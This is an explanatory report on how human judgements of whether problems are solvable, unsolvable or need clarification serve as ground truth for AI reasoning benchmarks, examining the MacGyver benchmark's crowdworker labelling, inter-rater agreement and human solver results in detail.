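# Human judgements of solvability as ground truth for AI reasoning benchmarks

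## What a solvability label is and why benchmarks need one

A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to measure how well AI systems, mostly large language models, reason. The problems come from school arithmetic, competition mathematics, physics, logic puzzles and everyday life. The benchmark's makers store the answer they believe is correct for each problem, and a model's score is the share of its responses that match. These stored answers are called the benchmark's ground truth, although they are sometimes wrong.

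Many benchmarks contain only problems that their makers believe have an answer. Others include problems with no answer, to catch models that confidently answer impossible questions, a fault that ordinary tests do not reveal. These benchmarks also need a solvability label for each problem, which gives the ground truth on whether it is solvable, unsolvable or needs clarification. A computer can work out the label for some puzzles by trying every possibility, but no program can do that for a question about hanging a picture without nails, so people have to judge it.

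Benchmark makers who never check solvability in effect label every problem solvable, and they can then mark correct answers wrong. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, on puzzles of increasing size. In one of these, River Crossing, N actor-agent pairs must cross a river in a boat with k seats, and no actor may be with another pair's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. They kept the boat at three seats and raised the number of pairs past five. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) points out that the puzzle has a solution only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1, so with three seats the limit is five pairs. A model that replied "six pairs cannot cross" would have been right, but *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*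 (2025) objects that the scoring gave such answers zero.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the puzzle using only solvable sizes, with the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and four seats, and had most trouble with four or five pairs and three seats. Shojaee and colleagues replied that their main finding stood because their models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, where an 11-move solution exists. Wrong labels cannot explain a failure at three pairs. However, the zeros beyond five pairs provide no evidence about reasoning, because no sequence of moves could have scored higher.

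If a benchmark labels a solvable problem unsolvable, it marks a correct solution wrong and gives models credit for giving up.

Expert-written benchmarks have similar problems. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists trace the source of 308 error cases across six physics benchmarks. The physicists attributed 194 to the benchmark itself (a wrong reference answer, or an ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete question), 95 to graders that rejected a correct answer, and only 19 to the model. Most of the cases came from questions on which one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every attempt, so the proportions describe recorded failures, not physics questions in general. Even so, they are a reason to check the questions before treating a low score as evidence of weak reasoning.

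### The three labels

A problem is **solvable** if someone can reach the stated goal under the stated conditions and the benchmark's rules. It is **unsolvable** if no acceptable solution exists under those conditions. It **needs clarification** if the text is too vague, incomplete or contradictory for a reader to say what would count as a solution.

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gives an example of a problem with a missing number: Janet had some eggs and ate one; how many are left? The paper writes this as y = x₀ − x₁, where x₀ is the number of eggs at the start, x₁ is the number eaten and y is the number left. The problem states that x₁ = 1 but does not give x₀. Li and colleagues call a problem underspecified if the constraints and known values together do not determine the value of the target, which here is y. The right label for this problem is therefore "needs clarification".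 Asking how many eggs Janet had at the start would provide the missing value and make the problem solvable. Asking how many she ate would not help, because the problem already gives that number.

The problem "find whole numbers x and y such that 2x + 4y = 7" is unsolvable because the left side is always even and 7 is odd. The problem is clearly stated, so asking its author for clarification would not help. If fractions are allowed, though, x = 3.5, y = 0 is a solution. A label therefore applies to a problem together with its conditions, and a verifier (a person paid to judge a problem or an answer) who misses the words "whole numbers" will label a different problem.

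The household repair comes from *MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of everyday physical problems. A few keys on a keyboard have stopped working, and the reader must fix them temporarily with push pins, envelopes, a rubber band and other stationery. The text does not explain why the keys stopped. If crumbs are in the way, the edge of an envelope might shift them, but if the circuit has failed, nothing on the list is likely to help. The problem needs clarification because whether it is solvable depends on the missing cause.

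Technical problems can be unclear too. In one of the physics questions that Ansari and colleagues repaired, solvers had to compute the lowest energy of a magnetic system to three decimal places. The question did not specify which of two standard conventions for the spin operators to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. A specialist could do all the physics correctly and still not know which number the benchmark's makers wanted.

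Li and colleagues distinguish two ways a problem can be unclear. In semantic ambiguity, the wording has several readings, and the problem has an answer under each. In underspecification, the wording has one clear reading, but a needed value or constraint is missing. The keyboard and egg problems are underspecified, while the problem with the missing physics convention is closer to ambiguous. In both cases a reader can't tell which answer is wanted, and this report labels both "needs clarification".

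Contradictory problems are hard to label. The whole-number equation is contradictory in a sense, because its conditions cannot all hold together, but the reader knows exactly what a solution would be and can prove that none exists. If a problem instead says that a rope is two metres long in one sentence and five in the next, the reader will suspect a mistake and will not know which problem to solve. These two kinds of contradiction can be hard to tell apart, and careful verifiers can disagree about where to draw the line.

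### What unsolvable does not mean

An unsolvable problem differs from an unsolved one. *ReliableMath* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts an equation that has no real solution with open questions such as those on David Hilbert's 1900 list. An open question can't be reliably labelled solvable or unsolvable until somebody settles it. Hilbert's tenth problem asked for a general procedure to decide whether polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients have whole-number solutions. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such procedure exists, which showed that a problem unsolved for seventy years was unsolvable.

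Questions with unknown answers also differ from questions with missing details. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets for testing whether models abstain when they should, separates the two by whether more information in the context would make the question answerable. It would for the question about Janet's eggs, but not for a question that has no agreed answer.

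A problem can be solvable even if it is too hard for the person trying it. In the game of 24, a player must combine four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24. Even a child can see that 1, 1, 1, 1 is impossible, because the largest number it can make is 4. Many adults give up on 3, 3, 8, 8, although 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24. Solvability and difficulty vary independently, and *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats them that way. For this game, a program establishes the paper's labels by enumerating every possible expression in exact fractions. The paper's unsolvable competition mathematics problems lack this guarantee, because language models wrote and checked the altered problems, and people then verified the test set by hand.

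The last confusion concerns safety. A benchmark's rules may exclude some solutions that would work physically. Tian and colleagues told their verifiers to accept only solutions that use the listed tools and are "safe and reasonable". In their example, someone wants to reheat takeaway food and the only source of heat is a car engine. The engine gets hot enough, but they judged cooking on it unsafe, so the problem is unsolvable under their rules. A reader who hasn't seen those rules could call it solvable without making a reasoning error. Judging a problem unsolvable also differs from refusing to answer it on policy grounds. A refusal to explain how to pick a lock is not a judgement about whether the lock will open, and Kirichenko and colleagues largely exclude such refusals from their benchmark.

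### Where benchmarks disagree about a missing condition

Researchers disagree on how to classify a problem like Janet's eggs. Li and colleagues treat it as one that calls for a clarifying question, and score a model on whether it picks the right question from a list. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) takes the school mathematics problems from *QuestBench*, with their wording unchanged, and uses them as "unanswerable" items. It counts hedging, "I don't know" and a request for clarification all as declining to answer.

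Xue and colleagues go further and count a problem with a necessary condition removed as unsolvable. They rank saying that the problem is unsolvable as the best response, "I don't know" as second best, and anything else as a failure. Under a literal reading of this scheme, a response that only asked how many eggs Janet started with would be a failure.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, rank the responses in almost the reverse order. Their training scale gives 1.0 for asking for the missing premise, 0.6 for a formula that contains the unknown (x₀ − 1 eggs), 0.3 for declining to answer, −0.3 for stating an assumption and answering on that basis, and −1.0 for making up a number without saying so. This ranking suits a conversation, where someone can answer the model's question, but Xue and colleagues' choice is easier to justify for a written test with no second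 turn. Because the same sensible reply can score well under one scheme and badly under the other, a model's rate of "recognising unsolvable problems" means little without knowing how the benchmark treats problems with missing conditions.

Deleting a sentence from a problem does not always remove a condition needed to solve it. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) describes a procedure that deletes a random sentence containing a number, then has a language model classify the remaining problem as solvable or unsolvable. If the problem is still solvable, the procedure marks the deleted sentence as redundant. A person or a program has to make this check before the solvability label is meaningful.

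### Rating, solving and grading

People contribute to these benchmarks in three ways. A verifier may rate a problem with one of the three labels. A participant may attempt the problem independently and submit an answer for scoring. A verifier may also grade an answer from a participant or a model. *MacGyver* used people in all three ways.

One working solution proves a problem solvable, but fifty failed attempts do not prove it unsolvable, because all fifty people may have missed the same trick. One common cause is functional fixedness, the tendency to overlook uses of an object other than its usual one. A participant who answers "unsolvable" may have a sound argument or may only have failed to find a solution. The label alone does not distinguish these cases, so there is good reason to store a reference answer, called the gold answer, with each problem. The gold answer is a worked solution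 if the problem is solvable and an explanation of why no solution exists if it is not.

A grader can assess a solver's response without judging whether the problem is solvable. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) instructs a language model judge to classify only how a solver finally treated a problem. The judge must classify even a failed or incorrect attempt as "solved", and must not determine whether the problem has a solution. These grades show what solvers believed, but cannot be used to correct a wrong solvability label. A grader who checks whether an answer works, however, may well come across a solution that the original raters missed.

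### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

When labels depend on people, makers usually report how far the raters agreed. A plain percentage flatters them if one label is common, since two raters who call nearly everything solvable will agree most of the time without reading closely. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement, the share of problems to which both raters gave the same label. Pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random in their own overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

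Suppose two raters judge 100 problems. They agree on 72 as solvable and 16 as unsolvable, and the other 12 split evenly.

| | Rater B: solvable | Rater B: unsolvable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: solvable | 72 | 6 | 78 |
| Rater A: unsolvable | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

Observed agreement is (72 + 16) / 100 = 0.88. Each rater chose "solvable" 78 times and "unsolvable" 22 times, so chance agreement is 0.78 × 0.78 + 0.22 × 0.22 = 0.657. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.657) / (1 − 0.657), or about 0.65. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreement. These raters disagreed on 12 problems, roughly 35% of the 34 or so expected by chance.

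Kappa depends heavily on the balance of labels. If the 88 agreements were 86 solvable and 2 unsolvable, with the same even split of the other 12, chance agreement would rise to 0.853 and kappa would drop to about 0.18. The low kappa fairly reflects agreement on the rarer label, since at least one rater called 14 problems unsolvable and both raters did so for only 2 of them. In the first example, both did so for 16 out of 28, which is weaker agreement than the overall 88% suggests.

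With all three labels, the formula for chance agreement has one more term. It multiplies the two raters' proportions for each label and adds the products, as *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* sets out. Kappa only compares raters with each other, so two people who overlook the same use of a coat hanger can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

For three or more raters, the usual method is to average over all pairs, so one unusual rater can pull the figure down. Vanbelle and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which five obstetricians classify 20 recordings of a baby's heart rate as normal or abnormal. Kappa is 0.45 for all five, but rises to 0.75 without the one who called 60% of the recordings abnormal. The other four called between 30% and 45% abnormal. Small samples also make kappa imprecise. For one pair of these doctors it is 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval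 from 0.38 to 1.00.

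## How crowdworkers labelled the MacGyver problems

The crowdworkers who labelled the *MacGyver* problems read a description of a situation and a list of objects, and judged from the text alone whether the objects could solve the problem. A language model had written the text, and the way it did so probably explains why some of the problems have no solution.

### How GPT-4 wrote the problems

Tian and colleagues used GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, to write problems because it could produce constrained situations faster than people. They gave it more than 50 tags for places and activities, such as hair styling, vehicle maintenance and desert survival. GPT-4 wrote the problems in batches of 15, which gave more varied results than writing them one at a time. A second program removed any new problem too similar in meaning to an existing one.

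GPT-4 then revised each problem twice. In the paper's example, someone wants to get cookies out of a tall jar too narrow for a hand. The available items are sticky tape, rubber bands, kitchen tongs and a pair of chopsticks slightly shorter than the jar. The tongs are the obvious solution, so the first revision makes them shorter than the jar too. To distract the solver, the second adds string, a straw, napkins and a magnet, which probably do not help.

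The cookies can still be retrieved. A solver could tape the chopsticks end to end and wrap more tape, sticky side out, around the tip. The text also doesn't rule out tipping the jar over. But a constraint that blocks one solution can block them all, and GPT-4 was not required to show that another remained. Tian and colleagues describe no step meant to make a problem unsolvable, so the unsolvable ones probably arose by accident in this way.

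Distracting objects cannot make a solvable problem unsolvable, because the solver can ignore them, but one of them might provide a solution to a problem that the added constraint had made unsolvable. A label for an early version therefore might not apply to the final text, which is what the verifiers judged.

### The verifiers and their instructions

Three verifiers judged each problem. They came from a pool of 160 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. All 160 had passed a qualification task, and they earned more than $18 an hour. The problems range from packing a suitcase to working on a farm or in a science laboratory, so each verifier probably knew some settings much better than others.

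The instructions told verifiers to decide for themselves whether each problem had a "safe and reasonable" solution that used only the listed tools. This test combines several questions that other researchers have split up. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), annotators separately mark whether an average person could carry out the solution with the materials it uses, whether it would physically harm a normal person, and whether it fully resolves the problem. Their marks show whether a solution failed because it was dangerous or because it would not work, whereas the "unsolvable" label in *MacGyver* covers both cases.

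The training example of an unsolvable problem is to heat takeaway food when the only heat source is a car engine. The listed tools include thin foil that tears easily, and the question asks the reader to consider the tools' condition, so a verifier might expect the weak foil to be the obstacle. The official explanation is that using the engine is dangerous, and it does not mention the foil.

Even with that example, verifiers had to decide how much danger was too much. Another *MacGyver* problem asks how to heat leftover pizza in a hotel room with an iron, foil, a kettle and some other items, without touching the pizza directly with the iron. Tian and colleagues treat the problem as solvable, and one of their printed answers is to wrap the pizza in foil and iron it. A verifier had to work out alone why a hot iron on foil is reasonable and a hot engine is not, and two careful people could easily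 disagree about that.

In the training example of an ambiguous problem, a keyboard's keys have stopped working for no stated reason. The problem does describe the tools in detail, with sticky notes that no longer stick and a paperclip that is too stiff. A verifier could therefore have decided that stationery was unlikely to fix the keyboard, whatever the fault, and answered "unsolvable". The choice of label mattered because unsolvable problems stayed in the benchmark, while ambiguous ones were removed.

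The instructions also used a version of the candle problem, a classic psychology puzzle, to show how to grade solutions. The solver must use a paper box, thumbtacks and matches to fix a candle to a wall so that no wax drips on the table below.

- Pinning the box to the wall and standing the candle in it is feasible and efficient.
- Sticking the candle to the wall with melted wax, and leaving the box on the desk to catch the drips, is feasible but inefficient.
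- Pinning the candle directly to the wall is infeasible, because it is not clear how thumbtacks would hold it.

### What the verifiers did on screen

Verifiers first judged whether the problem was solvable, choosing "yes", "no" or "ambiguous/contradicting". The next questions depended on their choice.

A verifier who chose "no" could explain why for a bonus of 50 cents. At 18 dollars an hour, that is the pay for 100 seconds, enough time to write a sentence or two. A verifier who chose "yes" then said whether an efficient solution needed unconventional use of a tool, meaning a use its makers did not intend, such as reaching a high shelf with a broomstick. Describing the unconventional use in a sentence or two also earned 50 cents.

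Because the bonuses were equal, verifiers had little financial reason to prefer one answer. But neither answer required proof, so a verifier could choose "yes" on a hunch, without writing out a solution, or "no" after a minute without ideas. Explanations were optional, and the ratings without one may well include many of the least considered.

After these questions, verifiers read an answer by GPT-4. Those who had chosen "yes" marked it as feasible and efficient, feasible but inefficient, infeasible, or wrong in saying that the goal was impossible. Those who had chosen "no" marked whether it gave the right reason the problem was unsolvable, gave a wrong reason, or wrongly proposed a solution. The screen for "no" also included a note that verifiers could change their solvability rating at any time, which the published screen for "yes" lacks.

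### What GPT-4's answer could correct or distort

Showing verifiers an answer is an easy way to catch solutions they missed. One *MacGyver* problem asks how to roll out dough without a rolling pin, and the available items include a full bottle of wine. A verifier held back by functional fixedness might not think of using the bottle as a roller, but would probably see that it would work once an answer mentioned it. The line inviting verifiers to reconsider was therefore well placed on the screen that showed the answer.

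The risk is that a bad solution sounds good. In another problem, someone has a flat tyre, a broken lug wrench, duct tape and a rusted metal pipe that breaks under force. One printed answer, to strengthen the pipe with duct tape and use it as a lever, sounds resourceful, but Tian and colleagues class the problem as unsolvable.

Most of GPT-4's answers pushed verifiers towards "solvable". It proposed a solution to 98.9% of the problems finally labelled solvable and 58.2% of those labelled unsolvable, or about nine in ten overall. The verifiers graded nearly half of these proposals as not working.

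*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) shows how strong such influence can be on a different task. In its experiment, 410 crowdworkers matched quotes from community conversations to a list of themes. Without help, a majority of the five workers on each quote chose only 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. When other workers could see GPT-4's suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%. GPT-4's accuracy, measured against the workers' labels on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although the model had not changed. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that showing several people the same suggestions raises their measured agreement. All three *MacGyver* verifiers read the same GPT-4 answer, so their kappa may partly reflect its influence.

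The effect on *MacGyver* was probably smaller. Schroeder's workers saw the suggestions before deciding, and choosing a theme is a matter of interpretation. *MacGyver* verifiers rated the problem first, and could then check the answer step by step against the list of tools. They labelled about 220 problems unsolvable even though GPT-4 had proposed a solution. Verifiers therefore often rejected GPT-4's answer, but these cases can't show how often it swayed them, because the problems where it did would now be labelled "solvable".

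Verifiers may also have left a wrong rating alone to save effort. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants had to correct each figure they marked as wrong, and they marked fewer as wrong than the others did. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was about the same (68%, against 66% for the others). *MacGyver* verifiers faced similar extra work if they changed "no" to "yes", because they then had to go back and answer a new set of questions.

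Beck and colleagues also found that participants caught 82% of simple slips, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that they could spot only by understanding the rules of the task. *MacGyver* verifiers probably noticed easily when an answer used a tool that was not on the list. Judging whether taped pipe will turn a wheel nut, or whether a method is reasonable, is more like catching the second kind of error.

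Tian and colleagues do not report how many ratings verifiers changed after reading GPT-4's answer. Saving each person's first rating as well as the final one would have shown this with almost no extra work. It would also have let them calculate two kappas, one for independent judgement and one for judgement after reading the answer.

### The labels that resulted

The finished benchmark has 1,683 problems, of which 1,306 (77.6%) are labelled solvable and 377 (22.4%) unsolvable. Among the solvable ones, 1,073 need unconventional use of a tool and 233 do not. Tian and colleagues discarded another 7% of problems that at least one verifier had called ambiguous or contradictory. This rule is a strict filter against unclear text, but it also means one careless verifier could remove a good problem that the other two found clear. Because these problems were discarded, "needs clarification" is not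 a label in the benchmark, although verifiers could choose it.

Average kappa was 0.67 for solvability. The final proportions allow a rough conversion into numbers of problems. If each verifier called 77.6% of problems solvable and the rest unsolvable, chance agreement is 0.776² + 0.224² = 0.652. A kappa of 0.67 then means that two verifiers disagreed on about 11.5% of problems:

1 − Pₒ = (1 − κ)(1 − Pₑ) = 0.33 × 0.348 ≈ 0.115

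With three verifiers and two labels, every split vote is two against one, so two of the three possible pairs disagree. The share of split votes is therefore 1.5 times the pairwise disagreement rate, or about 17%. This means roughly 290 of the 1,683 problems probably have a label that one of their three verifiers rejected, though the estimate ignores the "ambiguous" option.

Kappa for unconventional use was higher, at 0.77. Only verifiers who had called a problem solvable answered that question, so the figure excludes many of the cases people disagreed on most.

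Tian and colleagues released each problem with a solution, its solvability status and a note on whether it needs unconventional tool use. The status does not show whether the vote was unanimous, so anyone who wants to exclude doubtful labels needs the individual ratings.

### How the gold answers were made

To save work, Tian and colleagues first looked for gold answers among the GPT-4 answers that the verifiers had already read. They kept one only if all three verifiers accepted it as valid. Otherwise, they asked a worker to write a solution or an explanation.

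GPT-4's results show roughly how many gold answers people had to write. On the solvable problems, 18.9% of its answers were feasible and efficient, 42.5% were feasible but inefficient, 37.5% were infeasible, and 1.1% wrongly said that the goal was impossible. On the unsolvable problems, it gave the right explanation 38.8% of the time. People must therefore have written the gold answers for at least about 500 solvable problems and 230 unsolvable ones, more than two-fifths of the benchmark. The true number is probably higher, because a single objection was enough to reject GPT-4's answer.

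The unanimity requirement was stricter than the standard for solvability labels, some of which evidently rest on split votes, but it applied only to GPT-4's answers. Tian and colleagues describe no similar vote on the answers that people wrote. Inefficient solutions could also become gold answers, because the screen counted them as valid. A gold answer in *MacGyver* is therefore one way to solve the problem, and a grader should not mark a method wrong just because it is different or shorter.

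Writing gold answers also tested the labels. A worker would have had trouble writing a step-by-step solution to a problem that was really unsolvable, so this step had a fair chance of exposing a false "solvable" label. Explaining why a problem is unsolvable is a weaker check, because a worker could correctly show that the pipe is too weak and the belt too stretchy but still overlook a way to use the hardcover book.

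Tian and colleagues noticed that the Mechanical Turk workers who graded answers for them disagreed more often about whether a solution was efficient than about other matters. This was partly because a worker who did not know the best solution would call a clumsier one efficient.

### Whether the revisions made the problems harder

To see whether the two revisions worked, Tian and colleagues took 200 problems, collected GPT-4's answers to all three versions and had people grade them.

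| Version | Feasible and efficient | Feasible but inefficient | Infeasible | Says unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.1% | 36.8% | 24.0% | 0.1% |
| Constraint added | 34.7% | 32.2% | 31.7% | 1.4% |
| Distracting objects added | 25.4% | 37.9% | 35.7% | 1.0% |

The share of feasible and efficient answers fell from 39.1% to 25.4%. With 200 problems, chance could not plausibly explain a drop that large, although it could explain the first step of 4.4 points.

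Adding a constraint cut the share of feasible answers, whether efficient or inefficient, from 75.9% to 66.9%. Adding distracting objects lowered it only a little further, to 63.3%, but shifted many of the remaining feasible answers from efficient to inefficient. GPT-4 may still have been able to reach the goal but used objects it did not need.

The results are weaker evidence about solvability. A constraint that removes every solution also leads to infeasible answers, so the rise from 24.0% to 31.7% may reflect both problems that became harder and problems that became impossible. The constraints also targeted solutions that had come up in the dialogue with GPT-4, so GPT-4 was likely to do worse on the revised problems. People might find those problems more or less difficult than GPT-4 did.

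### How later studies use the labels

GPT-4's scores are out of date, but researchers still use the problems, which were labelled in 2023. In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) include *MacGyver* in a collection of creativity tests on which they compared 83 models released between 2024 and 2026.

The labels can still affect a model's score. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained small models on the word game Codenames and used *MacGyver* as one test of whether the models had become more creative. A language model graded the answers and was told to give the lowest mark to any that got solvability wrong. A model would therefore get the lowest mark for finding a solution that the verifiers missed in 2023.

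Other studies have dropped the solvability question. In *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) gave 100 *MacGyver* tasks to GPT-4.1-mini and had GPT-5.2 grade the solutions from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including physical feasibility and proper use of the tools. Feasibility averaged 3.44, and rose only to 3.52 when the prompt told the model to list each tool's parts and physical properties first. Qian and colleagues caution that relying on model judges makes creativity hard to measure rigorously.

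The *MacGyver* grading instructions in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) also omit solvability. A model judge scores each solution from 1 to 10 for unconventional thinking, whether the described actions would physically work, and how well the solution uses the available items. A correct explanation that the flat tyre cannot be changed describes no actions and uses no items, so the judge has no clear way to reward it under these criteria.

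## How independent solvers compared with the MacGyver labels

The verifiers could call a *MacGyver* problem solvable without working out a solution. In a second study, Tian and colleagues required people to write down their answers. The study was meant to compare people with language models, but it also shows how often people who had no part in making the labels disagreed with them about solvability.

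### What the participants did

The 252 participants were from the UK and joined through Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Each answered up to five of 323 problems, which Tian and colleagues call a representative sample of the benchmark. For each problem, they chose solvable, unsolvable or needs clarification. Those who chose "solvable" wrote a step-by-step solution, and the rest explained why the problem was unsolvable. This request was a poor fit for those who chose "needs clarification", because they could find a problem vague without concluding that it had no solution.

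Tian and colleagues recruited participants outside Mechanical Turk and the US, where they had found the verifiers, to keep the two groups from overlapping. A verifier who came back as a participant might have remembered GPT-4's answer to the problem. But some differences between the groups may come from nationality. For example, one problem mentions a lug wrench, which British drivers usually call a wheel brace.

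The two groups may also have worked under different rules. The published example of the participants' screen has only the problem, a request for a solution and a format for the steps. It doesn't include the verifiers' rule that a solution must be safe and reasonable. Unless participants read that rule elsewhere, they could not have known that the benchmark excluded dangerous answers. The screen's instruction to "write down a solution on your own" may also have encouraged some to propose solutions to unsolvable problems.

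### How the answers were graded

Three Mechanical Turk workers graded each answer, choosing one of six categories. Their average kappa was 0.71. The table gives the human results as percentages.

| Grade | Random answer | Average of all answers | Best answer per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Feasible and efficient solution | 27.6 | 26.2 | 72.8 |
| B. Feasible but less efficient solution | 27.6 | 28.7 | 15.2 |
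| C. Correctly says unsolvable, with the right reason | 9.9 | 12.9 | 10.8 |
| **Correct (A + B + C)** | **65.1** | **67.8** | **98.8** |
| D. Partly wrong | 5.6 | 5.1 | 0.6 |
| E. Mostly or entirely wrong | 10.8 | 10.2 | 0.6 |
| F. Wrong about solvability | 18.6 | 16.9 | 0.0 |

No participant attempted all 323 problems, so Tian and colleagues randomly picked one answer to each problem to represent an ordinary person. The 18.6% from these 323 answers has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so it is compatible with the 16.9% for all answers.

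The researchers scored each solution to a solvable problem by the worst of its three grades instead of the majority grade, because graders sometimes overrated clumsy solutions. For example, two votes for "efficient" and one for "less efficient" gave a B. Read literally, the rule also lets one grader who thinks a solution is infeasible overrule two who accept it, so the success rates may be somewhat too low.

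The published grading screen shows the problem and the answer, but neither the solvability label nor the gold answer. Graders apparently had to decide for themselves whether a problem was solvable before they could mark a participant wrong about it. An F therefore means the participant disagreed with the graders, and only indirectly with the label. The graders came from the same pool of 160 workers as the verifiers, so they probably shared many assumptions with them, and some may have labelled problems they graded.

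### What the results say about the labels

The best-answer column counts a problem as correct if any participant got it right. Tian and colleagues describe the resulting 98.8% as a form of collective wisdom, but several attempts at each problem would produce a high figure anyway. If every answer had a 67.8% chance of being correct, regardless of the problem, at least one of four answers would be correct 1 − 0.322⁴ = 98.9% of the time. The participants also had no way of knowing which of their answers was best. A majority of answers was correct on 79.3% of problems, which is a fairer measure of what a group could achieve by voting.

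The column is more useful as a check on solvability. On 88.0% of the problems, or about 284, at least one participant wrote a solution that the graders accepted as feasible. These solutions came from people who had not seen the labels, and they are good evidence that those problems are solvable. This is reassuring for studies that use only the solvable part of the benchmark, such as *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, which drew 300 problems at random from that part. The study can't confirm an "unsolvable" label in the same way.

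### What written answers reveal

In one problem, someone building a snowman has lost their gloves, and their hands are getting too cold. They have a litre of just-boiled water, a snow scoop, a hairbrush, a small shovel, a plastic lid, a thermos and a pair of thick wool socks, which are damp and would make their hands colder. Tian and colleagues print no participant's answer to this problem, but we can imagine three. One person might move and shape the snow with the scoop and shovel, without touching it. Another might fill the thermos with hot water and hold it for warmth, forgetting that a thermos keeps heat in. A third might soak the socks in the water and wear them as mittens, which risks a scald and leaves the hands wet. All three would choose "solvable", so their ratings would agree, although only the first has a good solution.

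For the hotel pizza problem, GPT-4's printed answer is to wrap the pizza in foil and heat it with steam from the kettle. Participants suggested a more efficient method that uses foil and the iron. They took a layer of foil to be enough to satisfy the rule against direct contact with the iron. Someone who thought the rule excluded the iron altogether could still have chosen "solvable" and used the hairdryer, which is also on the list. The ratings would match even though the people had understood the problem differently.

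Written answers are most valuable when a solver gives up. In another problem, aphids are attacking some flowers, and the solver has garlic, a spray bottle of water, powdered eggshells, concentrated dish soap, a tray and some string. GPT-4 proposed soaking crushed garlic in water to make a repellent. The human answer that Tian and colleagues print begins "Tough. I don't know how to repel aphids". If this person chose "unsolvable", a rating alone would count as a judgement that no solution exists, although the person only admitted to not knowing one. The person who answered the flat-tyre problem, by contrast, wrote that none of the tools is strong enough, which a grader can check against the list.

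### Did the participants make mistakes, or did the labels?

The simplest explanation for the 18.6% is that participants were wrong. Some lacked the knowledge they needed, as with the aphids. Tian and colleagues found that people did better than GPT-4 on household and personal problems, and worse on gardening, farming and fishing. People also did badly on some everyday problems that most adults have never tried, such as making a sundial and demonstrating refraction without a prism. These comparisons use all six grades, so they do not show what caused the F grades in particular, but they suggest that inexperience was a common reason for failure.

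The wrong answers were also spread widely over the problems. Tian and colleagues report that every answer was correct on 61 of the 323 problems, and at least a fifth were correct on 319. Nobody got the other four right, which is about the number that the 98.9% calculation above would predict by chance. If 5% of the labels had been plainly wrong, and the graders had made the same mistake, sensible participants would all have been marked wrong on about 16 problems. Obvious labelling errors must therefore have been rare in the sample.

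Borderline problems are harder to rule out, because they split careful people instead of making everyone fail. The verifiers' kappa implies that two of them disagreed on about 11.5% of problems, and a fourth verifier would probably have disagreed with the majority label no more often than that. Participants got solvability wrong in 16.9% of all their answers, so borderline cases could explain much of that figure but probably not all of it. This comparison is rough, since reading GPT-4's answer may have made the verifiers agree more often.

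Participants could also choose "needs clarification", but none of the six grades gives credit for that answer. Graders probably gave such answers an F, although Tian and colleagues do not say how they handled them. They had already removed every problem that a verifier called ambiguous, so they may have expected few requests for clarification, but a participant could still reasonably ask whether ironing pizza through foil counts as touching it directly. The results do not include the number of people who chose this option, so it could account for almost none of the 18.6% or for a substantial part.

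Asking participants about the gold answer would have helped to separate these explanations, but Tian and colleagues don't report doing so. For *CreativityBench*, Qian and colleagues had ten annotators with a science or engineering background choose the best object, and the best part of it, for each task. The annotators then compared their choice with the gold solution and judged whether the reasons for preferring the gold solution were convincing. A *MacGyver* participant who had answered "unsolvable" could likewise have admitted missing a solution or explained why the gold one would not work. Some participants would probably have deferred to the gold answer too easily, so objections would have been more informative than agreement.

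### How many people answered each problem

The paper gives two figures for the number of human answers per problem. The description of the study gives an average of six, and one caption refers to the best answer "out of 6". The caption of the results table has "out of 4", and the discussion also refers to four human answers.

An average of six answers per problem is impossible if the other numbers are right. If 252 people each answered at most five problems, they gave at most 1,260 answers, or 3.9 per problem. An average of six would require 1,938 answers, nearly eight from each participant.

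The number of answers also varied between problems. Tian and colleagues report that at least 80% of the answers were correct on 121 problems, including 61 where all of them were. The other 60 each had at least one wrong answer. One wrong answer out of four would lower the share to 75%, so each of these 60 problems must have had at least five answers. An average of about four answers, varying by problem, is consistent with everything except the statements that give the number as six.

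### Why the detection rate for unsolvable problems is unknown

Tian and colleagues' results don't show how many of the unsolvable problems people recognised. The 9.9% of random answers with a C is a share of all answers, including those to solvable problems. Converting it to a share of answers to unsolvable problems requires the number of unsolvable problems among the 323, which the paper does not report, and its results point to several different values.

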